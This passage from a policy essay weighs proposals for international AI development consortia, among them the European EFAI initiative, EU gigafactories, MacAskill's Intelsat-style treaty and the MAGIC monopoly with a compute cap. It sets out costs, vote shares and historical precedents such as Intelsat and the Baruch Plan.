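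If a consortium published such methods, as CERN's rule would require, OpenAI could use them with perhaps fifty times the chips. Abecassis and colleagues seem aware of this, because they want members to share industrial secrets among themselves and protect them. A laboratory committed to open science can't keep its main results secret.

They also see an unmet demand for AI that banks, hospitals and manufacturers can control and rely on, and middle powers with strong data protection and courts might be trusted to supply it. This is plausible, but American companies want the same customers, and more capable models often make fewer mistakes. Continuity may be a better selling point for the consortium. After June 2026, an American developer can't promise a foreign hospital that the US government will never withdraw the model, while a consortium could at least promise that no single government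 would make that decision alone.

The plan leaves open how members would divide control and income. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to the models could be equal or depend on what they contributed. Member states would supervise an appointed leadership that could act without waiting for consensus. Abecassis and colleagues expect members to disagree about whom to exclude from the technology, and they see this as an advantage because it makes it harder to withhold a model from everyone else. The same disagreements could also delay urgent decisions.

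Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment would pay off even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because it would produce better datasets, bring researchers back and help governments understand the technology. But they say only competitive models would free members from dependency and weakness. A consortium that fell short would be useful as a research programme, but its members would need another way to address those problems.

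### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is the first attempt to put part of this reasoning into practice. According to the Élysée, its first phase has more than €1 billion in funding, including the €800 million from private partners. The participating countries plan to provide their 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

EFAI's legal body does not exist yet, though operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. At EFAI's launch, the European Commission promised to speed up the approvals for its European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EU created this legal form in 2022 through Decision 2022/2481, which sets much of the governance in advance. At least three member states must take part. An assembly of the members makes the main decisions and appoints a director. Companies may join, but the states together must hold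 a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about work funded by its own programmes.

These rules give the states formal control, but the private partners will also have influence because they supply most of the announced money and could decline to renew it. AMD has a particular interest, since a laboratory that designs its methods around AMD's chips would be good advertising. EFAI will also have an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one of its members, Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

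Like the Oxford plan, EFAI's research programme favours new methods. Its founders want to look beyond large language models, keep leading researchers in Europe and give rise to new companies. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a French news report, gives models of the physical world as an example of the new designs. Such models learn how objects and surroundings behave, which could be useful for robots.

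EFAI will have to compete with European as well as American companies for recruits. At the same Paris summit, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European groups made a separate pledge to speed up AI development, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, which is much more immediately attractive to governments than a laboratory whose results may take a decade to matter.

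### How large EFAI is

A chip running without pause works 8,760 hours a year, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips in constant use.

| Facility | Chips | EFAI's compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, the German supercomputer | 24,000 | 48% |
| Stargate Norway, a private site in Narvik | 100,000 | 11% |
| The laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed | 400,000 | 3% |

The size of the Norwegian site comes from The Good Lobby, a campaign group. In the last row, each of the 200,000 superchips in Juijn and colleagues' budget counts as two GPUs. The percentages are rough because chips differ in speed, and EFAI's hours could come from older or newer machines.

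How the computing hours are distributed matters as much as their total. EFAI could train one fairly large model if it received all of Jupiter for 174 days. A few thousand chips at each of several centres would let it run many experiments but no single large job.

According to DeepSeek's technical report on its 2024 model V3, the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, not counting earlier experiments. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover about 36 such runs. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier when it came out, but two years later it is far behind. EFAI will have enough compute to test whether a new kind of model works at a respectable size, but not enough to build it at the size of the leaders' systems.

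EFAI's private money is €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Juijn and colleagues' laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, about 66 times as much. The full €800 million (about $920 million) would cover four days of OpenAI's spending at its third-quarter rate. Much of that spending goes on serving customers, but if only a tenth went on developing new models, the €800 million would still cover only 40 days of development.

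The public compute may be worth more than the cash. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, EFAI's 11,400 chips would cost €200 million a year, and raising the supply to 50,000 would add nearly €700 million a year. That increase would be large for a research programme but very small relative to the seven countries' combined output of nearly $14 trillion. EFAI's founders chose to start small, and they could expand it if the early work went well and there were chips to rent.

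### The gigafactories

Europe's supply of chips depends largely on EuroHPC, whose purchases so far are modest by the standards of AI companies. LUMI-AI, a supercomputer that EuroHPC and six countries ordered for Finland, will cost €388 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The French state-owned company Bull will build it with European cooling and connections between the chips, but AMD will supply the chips.

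The gigafactories would be much larger. According to european.cloud (2026), the plan is for up to seven sites, with as much as €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion that the organisers hope to attract from private investors. Eighteen countries joined the procurement. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the winners should be known early in 2027. Agence Europe reports a minimum of 100,000 high-performance processors per site after two phases, with at least 40,000 in the first, for at least part of the programme.

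This is slower than Abecassis and colleagues assumed. They expected five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but construction may now begin in that year. A middle-power consortium that depends on this capacity would probably have to wait until 2028 or later. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by then.

The sites also won't belong to a consortium. According to DW, the bidders are groups of technology companies, cloud providers, public bodies and investors. Private money should cover about two-thirds of the cost, and the investors will want paying customers. A state that needs capacity can order it in advance, as France did when it committed €100 million for its public administrations. At €2 an hour, that sum would buy half a year's worth of EFAI's planned computing time. The seven founders could place a joint order for EFAI in the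 same way, but they would compete for time with the start-ups, universities and public agencies that the European Commission says it wants the sites to serve.

The Commission hopes that steady demand from gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI processors and eventually to make them. For now it has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A European consortium would control its models and data centres some years before its hardware, and it might never control the hardware.

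### Buying access

The cheapest alternative to building is to keep buying access to American models and negotiate better terms. A government could ask for long contracts, notice before any withdrawal, and copies of the weights in secure data centres on its own territory. But a US export-control order overrides a company's contract, so the US government would have to agree to these terms as well.

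Countries can also buy hardware without deciding what they will run on it. In October 2026, Germany announced an agreement with Nvidia, reportedly worth several hundred million euros, to bring more of the company's chips into the country. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, thought the agreement sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications. Holger Hoos, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the Oxford plan. The two positions are compatible if the applications are built on a shared base model, but the model and the applications compete for the same money. A government that expects to succeed with medical or industrial software may prefer to buy the best general model available and spend its own funds on the software.

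### Bargaining with the supply chain

Some middle powers supply things the United States needs, such as lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and essential materials and memory chips from Japan and South Korea. Instead of building a rival laboratory, they could offer reliable supply in exchange for dependable access to American frontier AI. The American-led Pax Silica partnership gives them a forum for negotiating this. It held a summit in Washington in June 2026, during the Anthropic withdrawal. The summit was meant to strengthen cooperation on AI and strategic supply chains, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026), a Finnish government announcement.

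This kind of leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, American companies would still have all their chips, and a shortage of new ones would take a year or more to affect them, whereas the US government can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. Stopping sales would also hurt ASML, whose machines contain American parts that the US government could withhold in return. Only a handful of countries have this leverage. Luxembourg and Poland can't use ASML's position unless the Netherlands agrees to bargain on their behalf, which would require something like a consortium anyway.

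Abecassis and colleagues reply that building and bargaining reinforce each other, because a country with its own model loses less if talks fail. This seems right, provided the model is good enough to use. Finland is pursuing more than one option. It helped found EFAI, attended the Pax Silica summit, and joined Norway in an appeal for human control of the most advanced AI. Pekkarinen (2026) describes the appeal in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*.

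### Building one tier below the frontier

Middle powers could also aim to stay a year or two behind the leaders, using open models where possible and training their own otherwise. Abecassis and colleagues project that a training run at the 2028 frontier would cost $6.6 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for one at the scale of the 2027 frontier and $1.1 billion for one at the scale of 2026. A one-year delay would therefore save more than half the cost, and a two-year delay about five-sixths. Followers can save more by copying methods that the leaders have already tested.

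Abecassis and colleagues reject this strategy for several reasons. Licences for open models can forbid military or commercial uses. Once such models become useful for making weapons, governments may stop developers from releasing new ones. The leaders earn the income that pays for the next generation of models, while the follower's whole economy works with inferior tools. If AI takes over much of AI research, the gap could grow too fast for any follower to close.

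The objection about licences is the weakest, because a consortium that trained its own second-tier model would not need one. An end to open releases would be more serious because the follower would have less to copy, but countries could still use the models they had already downloaded. The argument about AI research is the strongest, and it depends on a speed-up that is still uncertain and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind report very differently.

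How much a delay matters also depends on the use. A ministry can translate documents or process tax returns with last year's model and lose little. A cybersecurity agency may need the newest model, because an attacker who has it could find weaknesses that an older one misses. For most civilian purposes, a dependable second-tier model would therefore protect middle powers from another June 2026 at a fraction of the price. The case for building a frontier model rests mainly on security, where governments are least willing to share what they have.

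## A US-led commercial consortium on the model of Intelsat

Brundage's plan needs the United States but gives it little reason to join, and the middle-power plans do without it. Another proposal offers the United States a majority of the votes. It is modelled on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global satellite system. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar made the comparison in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill later drafted a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

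### How Intelsat began

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson submitted a reply recommending a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The United States was behind in the space race overall but ahead in communications satellites, so it could win in that area soon.

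The telephone company AT&T already wanted to build its own network of medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. Most calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. It preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and work with simpler ground stations.

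In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half the shares and the public owned the other half. The President appointed three of the fifteen directors. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the US government at that point had not consulted any foreign partner and had no serious plan for how a joint system would work.

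European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and decided to bargain as a bloc. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected demands for one vote per country. The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, only two years after the law that created Comsat.

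### Shares and votes from 1964

The full text of the agreement is in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed share of the costs, which the negotiators estimated at $200 million, and held the same share of the satellites and the votes. The shares reflected each country's expected use of the system, estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic. This traffic included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those from California to Hawaii, which increased the American share. Comsat held and paid for the American share.

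*Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal, lists the opening shares of all nineteen countries:

| Member | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9% |
| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip for 61.0%. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the votes between them, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. The United States would therefore keep at least 50.6% of the votes if it started with 61.0%, but could lose its majority if it started with 60.1%.

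The system was governed by a committee of the larger members and of small ones that had combined their shares. It tried to act unanimously and usually did. Otherwise, a simple majority of the votes was enough for most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen matters needed more support, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches. For these, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more of the votes than the largest member did, which at the start meant 73.5%.

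The other eighteen countries together held 39% of the vote, so they could pass nothing without the United States. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, the United States had 69.5% and still needed some European votes. But if the committee hadn't decided within 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for decisions on the type of satellite and on the budgets, contracts and launches of the first system. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, which can hardly be a coincidence. On those matters, Europe could delay the United States for 60 days, but after that could block it only by winning over one of the three.

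Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. It chose the best bid, but when bids were equally good, it tried to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares. Members could use the resulting inventions in the system without paying royalties. Users paid charges that covered the running costs and gave the investors a return. Comsat launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The agreement set a target of basic global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat didn't achieve that coverage until 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

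### How the United States lost control

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements, which were due to start by January 1970. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power in the second negotiation. For the same reason, the United States tried to make the interim period as long as it could. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

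The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) still tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, but it added an assembly in which every state had one vote. On the board, which ran the organisation, no member could now cast more than 40% of the votes. A decision of substance needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors but three, whatever their shares. The United States therefore could not pass a decision alone, and it needed three other governors to be certain of blocking one. Comsat also lost the management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

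Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade, partly because the United States had launchers that its allies lacked and from 1965 refused to launch competing communications satellites. American policy changed in 1984, when President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest. A private company, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* that the new companies objected to Intelsat's immunity from lawsuits and its freedom from tax in many countries. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), Intelsat's own decision-makers had come to think that an intergovernmental body made decisions too slowly for a competitive market. Congress called for privatisation in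 March 2000. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a company in Bermuda, whose shares went to the former members. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005.

### Why choose Intelsat over CERN or the Manhattan Project

MacAskill and Hadshar define AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They expect people to use it mainly for commerce, whereas CERN does science and the Manhattan Project built a weapon. Intelsat sold a service that was also strategically important. Its founders had to settle who owned the system, who got the contracts and who received the income, and CERN's rules are little help with that.

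MacAskill and Hadshar also think Intelsat's history shows that a leading country can keep a majority while giving its allies a real say in the most important decisions. A small group can reach agreement quickly, especially if it postpones the hardest questions. And the founders of a joint project can influence which technology is adopted, as the US government did when it chose geostationary satellites over AT&T's design. An Intelsat for AI might do this by paying for useful applications and banning dangerous ones. They don't claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two, or that states should build AGI together at all.

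Proponents of the Intelsat model admit that several parts of it don't carry over to AI. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, while companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. That dependence should get the allies better terms, though it could slow the negotiations.

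AGI would also be worth far more than Intelsat was. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes agreement easier, since even a small share of an enormous gain is worth having. It could just as well make agreement harder, because members would have more reason to fight over each percentage point.

The military difference seems the most serious. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, and the 1971 agreement left facilities used only for national security outside its rules, so governments could share the commercial system without sharing the military one. Commercial and military uses of AGI would be much harder to separate, because a model that can run a company's logistics can probably run an army's. MacAskill and Hadshar answer that a small membership, perhaps only the Five Eyes, would reduce the problem, and that AI might eventually help to monitor how members use the shared models. A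 small membership does make secrets easier to keep, but it doesn't give the United States a reason to let even close allies vote on a military asset.

### The draft treaty of January 2026

The core idea of MacAskill's design, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run everything else. MacAskill sets a higher bar for AGI here than in 2025, requiring that it do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He calls the design a work in progress, doesn't plan to continue this line of research, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI's contribution to AI research will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial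 incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe.

**Members.** The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus four that are important to chip production, namely Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, much as the Europeans did in the 1960s. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. He would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse that. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely, but it could join later as "Chinese Taipei". He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one.

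**Ownership.** The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. The consortium would sell the remaining 23% to later investors in stages to fund successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals would not have a vote. A country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board.

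Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The major decisions are which company does the work, limits on the values and loyalties built into the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who may commercialise the technology, whether to exclude an applicant, whether a country is keeping the rules, enforcement, and changes to the treaty. Budgets are not on this list, although the United States needed allied votes for Intelsat's budgets in 1964.

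**Development.** The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft, a member would need permission for any outside training run above 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A current GPU performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a run at the limit would take about 700 million GPU-hours, equal to seven years of the computing time promised to EFAI. Germany and the Netherlands could belong to both projects.

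Non-member countries that stay below the limit and don't attack members would be in good standing. They could take part in AI-related trade, and they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, their share of the 10%, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut all other non-members out of AI-related trade.

Half of the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch, in case the United States seized the data centres after AGI arrived. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. In a milder version, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

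The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required six of the nine founders. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. The key would be the value at zero of a random degree-five polynomial, and each founder would receive a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points are equally consistent with every possible key, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it. This protects weights in storage, but chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Once six founders had agreed to decrypt the weights, whoever controlled the building where the chips were kept might be able to copy them. Preventing this would require the kind of protected chip that, according to Brundage, can't yet hold a full-sized model.

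The treaty would be an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's 1964 agreement. Its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no rule for what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. Under the 1964 agreement, the old rules stayed in force until the new ones were ready, which helped the United States for three extra years. The timing would also be worse for the allies than it was with Intelsat, because they would renegotiate after AGI existed, when the country that controlled most of it might need them least. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves say that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its lead to grow.

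### A vote on releasing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is a major decision for the board. A proposal to do so needs 66.7% of the votes and the support of six founders, assuming that countries have bought all of the 23%, that the countries in good standing can vote with their 10%, and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of just under 1.9% each.

| In favour | Votes | Founders | Result |
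|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Fails: too few votes |
| The same, plus all countries in good standing | 71.4% | 6 | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85% | 1 | Fails: too few founders |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails: too few votes |

The United States can block any decision, ordinary or major. Any four founders can block a major decision, however small their shares. If the other eight founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, too little for a seat on the board, yet its agreement to a major decision would count as much as Germany's. The non-founders together hold 33% of the votes, a third of a percentage point too few to block a major decision that all nine founders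 support.

If companies buy the whole 23%, only the other 77% of the equity carries votes, because company shares are non-voting. The American 52% then becomes 67.5% of the votes, which gives the United States a two-thirds majority on its own. The only remaining check is the need for six founders, which appears in MacAskill's description of the proposal but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but under the draft as it stands, the allies could lose all their influence if companies such as Microsoft and Apple bought the full 23%.

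Even with the rule, the allies have only a veto. They can stop the project from deploying a model, but the contractor may already be using that model to build the next one.

### Why would the leader join?

The United States didn't need partners to pay for or build a satellite system. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell, and it ordered its first satellite before the interim agreement existed. No ally was putting serious pressure on the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar take this as evidence that a leading country may choose to share because it gains more that way.

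But the United States needed other countries to take part to get what it wanted in 1964. A satellite call to Brazil required a ground station there. Satellites also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. And the United States could hardly win a propaganda victory in developing countries by imposing a system on them. By contrast, customers need only an internet connection to use a frontier model. American companies already sell access to their models around the world, and no foreign government has a vote on how they train them.

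MacAskill therefore needs other reasons, and he begins with cost. The founders would pay in proportion to their equity. If the countries in good standing got their 10% free, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost (52 of every 90 dollars) for 52% of the profit. That isn't a bargain for a country that can raise the money itself. Private investors currently pay for most frontier training in the United States, so the government has little cost to share. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which might be too much for private investors, but extending the projections of Abecassis and colleagues to 2030 gives about $38 billion for that run. Cost is a strong reason for a consortium only if the true figure is closer to MacAskill's.

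He also expects a joint project to attract researchers, including some Americans, who would refuse to help one country dominate the world. This is plausible for a few important researchers, but nobody knows how many would refuse.

Chips are a better reason, because a treaty could give the United States priority access to advanced chips, persuade suppliers to expand, and keep their products from US rivals. The allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell to China, close their markets or build their own AGI. MacAskill's list of possible threats also includes cyberattacks and war. He accepts that many of these are far from anything governments would do today, but thinks that could change if they believed AGI was close. However, the founders would be bargaining without Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced chips, and withholding lithography machines would take a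 long time to have an effect.

His best reply is that the United States would give up very little. It would keep its majority, its veto and half of the compute, so even weak incentives might be enough. That is true for most decisions, but deployment counts as a major one. A president who believed that a new model could decide a war would need five foreign governments to agree before using it. The United States would surely ask for the exemption that Intelsat's members gave their military satellites. If the allies granted it, they would lose their say over the uses they fear most.

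MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to join if they foresee AI rapidly improving itself, because they would then accept large sacrifices and take the allies' threats more seriously. But he thinks they probably won't foresee it. The other founders have a simpler motive, since otherwise they may have no influence over AGI.

American policy in 2026 gives the premise little support. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June cut off allied customers along with everyone else, and that month's executive order gave other governments no vote on releases. The best of MacAskill's incentives is a secure chip supply, but the United States is pursuing that through Pax Silica, which doesn't require it to share control of its models.

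The same events do weaken one of the differences that MacAskill and Hadshar pointed out in 2025. Washington now helps decide when frontier models reach the public, a power it lacked when companies made those decisions alone. It could bring that power under a treaty, but governments rarely share a new power before they have had trouble using it.

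## A single consortium with a monopoly on frontier training

MacAskill's treaty would bar its members from training large models on their own, but it could only put pressure on countries that stayed outside. Other proposals would let a single international body train frontier models and forbid everyone else in the world to do so. The idea goes back to 1946, when American officials proposed the same kind of monopoly over atomic energy.

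### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives and, as chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

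The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. Countries would keep their own mines and plants but promise not to build bombs, and inspectors would check that they complied. After several weeks, the five agreed that this could not work.

Producing atomic power and producing a bomb take much of the same work, so inspectors would often see the same activity whether or not the owner meant to cheat. Inspection would also take a great many people. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separated uranium by diffusion, and they would have to check people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the field, and they couldn't look for a type of factory they had never heard of. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to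 start a secret programme of its own.

The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines, run the plants that could make bomb material, and carry out all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. The Authority would keep reconsidering which activities were dangerous and would place its plants and stockpiles to maintain a strategic balance among nations.

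Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. The consultants' main example, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is uranium mining. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where each mine's output goes. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Because the Authority's staff would also be doing research, they would recognise new bomb-making methods when they saw them.

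All of this depended on uranium, because every known route to a bomb required it and relatively few places had rich deposits. Barnard and colleagues admit that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the consultants' work but changed its approach to enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

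Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal to keep the veto and ban nuclear weapons first, leaving the question of how to check that everyone obeyed until afterwards. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. Under the American plan, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

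Stalin would probably have refused any version of the Baruch Plan. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the plan would also have limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American advantage for a time. Soviet diplomats accepted international inspection in autumn 1946, but they wanted it under the Security Council, where they had a veto.

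On 31 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote fits Zaidi and Dafoe's finding in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to stop the plan.

Advocates of an AI monopoly know this history. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. The dispute over stages also suggests that a country that is behind may see a monopoly as a trap, because it freezes everyone's position. The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, and they could at least stop at the same time. But the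 United States has far more AI compute than China, and a country that supplies most of a monopoly's chips will expect to run it.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar authority for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They note that AGI has no agreed definition, so in practice the consortium's monopoly would cover any model that takes more than a set amount of compute to train. They want the consortium to be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported.

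The consortium's facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could train advanced AI. Member states would impose a moratorium on such training elsewhere. They would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to prevent any training run above a set limit, and they would verify one another's enforcement. Eventually they would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build specialised systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud.

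MAGIC would aim to build models as safely as possible, however long it took. Its researchers would start by trying to roughly match the capabilities of GPT-4, the leading system of 2023, using designs that people could understand and prove safe. If that worked, they would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for any of these safer designs.

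The facility would have no internet connection. Staff would know only their own part of the work, go through background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. A neutral country such as Singapore might host the site. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety in research but be harder to guard.

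Every country could join, though the United States and China might lead at first. Most members would take part only in the moratorium, because letting all of them into the research would make theft too easy. In return, they would share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which MAGIC could give to every member at almost no extra cost. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also divide the economic gains, though the paper doesn't specify a formula.

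It also leaves aside whether countries would ever agree to the moratorium, and which laws they would need to enforce it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest only that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could lead to a treaty. They cite as one precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But the chemical industry had substitutes to sell, while MAGIC would have to invent a safe substitute for the AI its members had already banned.

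### The compute cap

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025; first published in 2023) explains the cap that would enforce the monopoly, which has two thresholds. Only MAGIC may train models above the higher one. Between the two, a company must first convince a regulator that its model keeps the risk of extinction acceptably low, and below the lower one, MAGIC would not interfere. MAGIC would set the thresholds and adjust them over time. It would also maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies, with regular drills. In one example, regulators would have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

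Miotti recommends starting the higher threshold at 10^24 operations. That would take a current GPU about 700,000 hours, so EFAI will receive enough computing time for such a run every two and a half days. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The cap was therefore a twentieth of the operations used to train a model already on the market when Miotti proposed it, and a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, according to the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. A cap of 10^24 would stop companies from training replacements for models they already sell, as well as larger models.

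Miotti hoped that the United States or Britain would quickly adopt a national cap, that countries would then see a draft treaty six months after Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, and that most major AI powers would sign within a year of it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies instead made voluntary commitments, an approach that Miotti's paper rejects as inadequate. Miotti's companion text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets out the cap as a draft treaty. It doesn't mention an exempt consortium, so countries could adopt the cap without creating MAGIC.

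### Later versions

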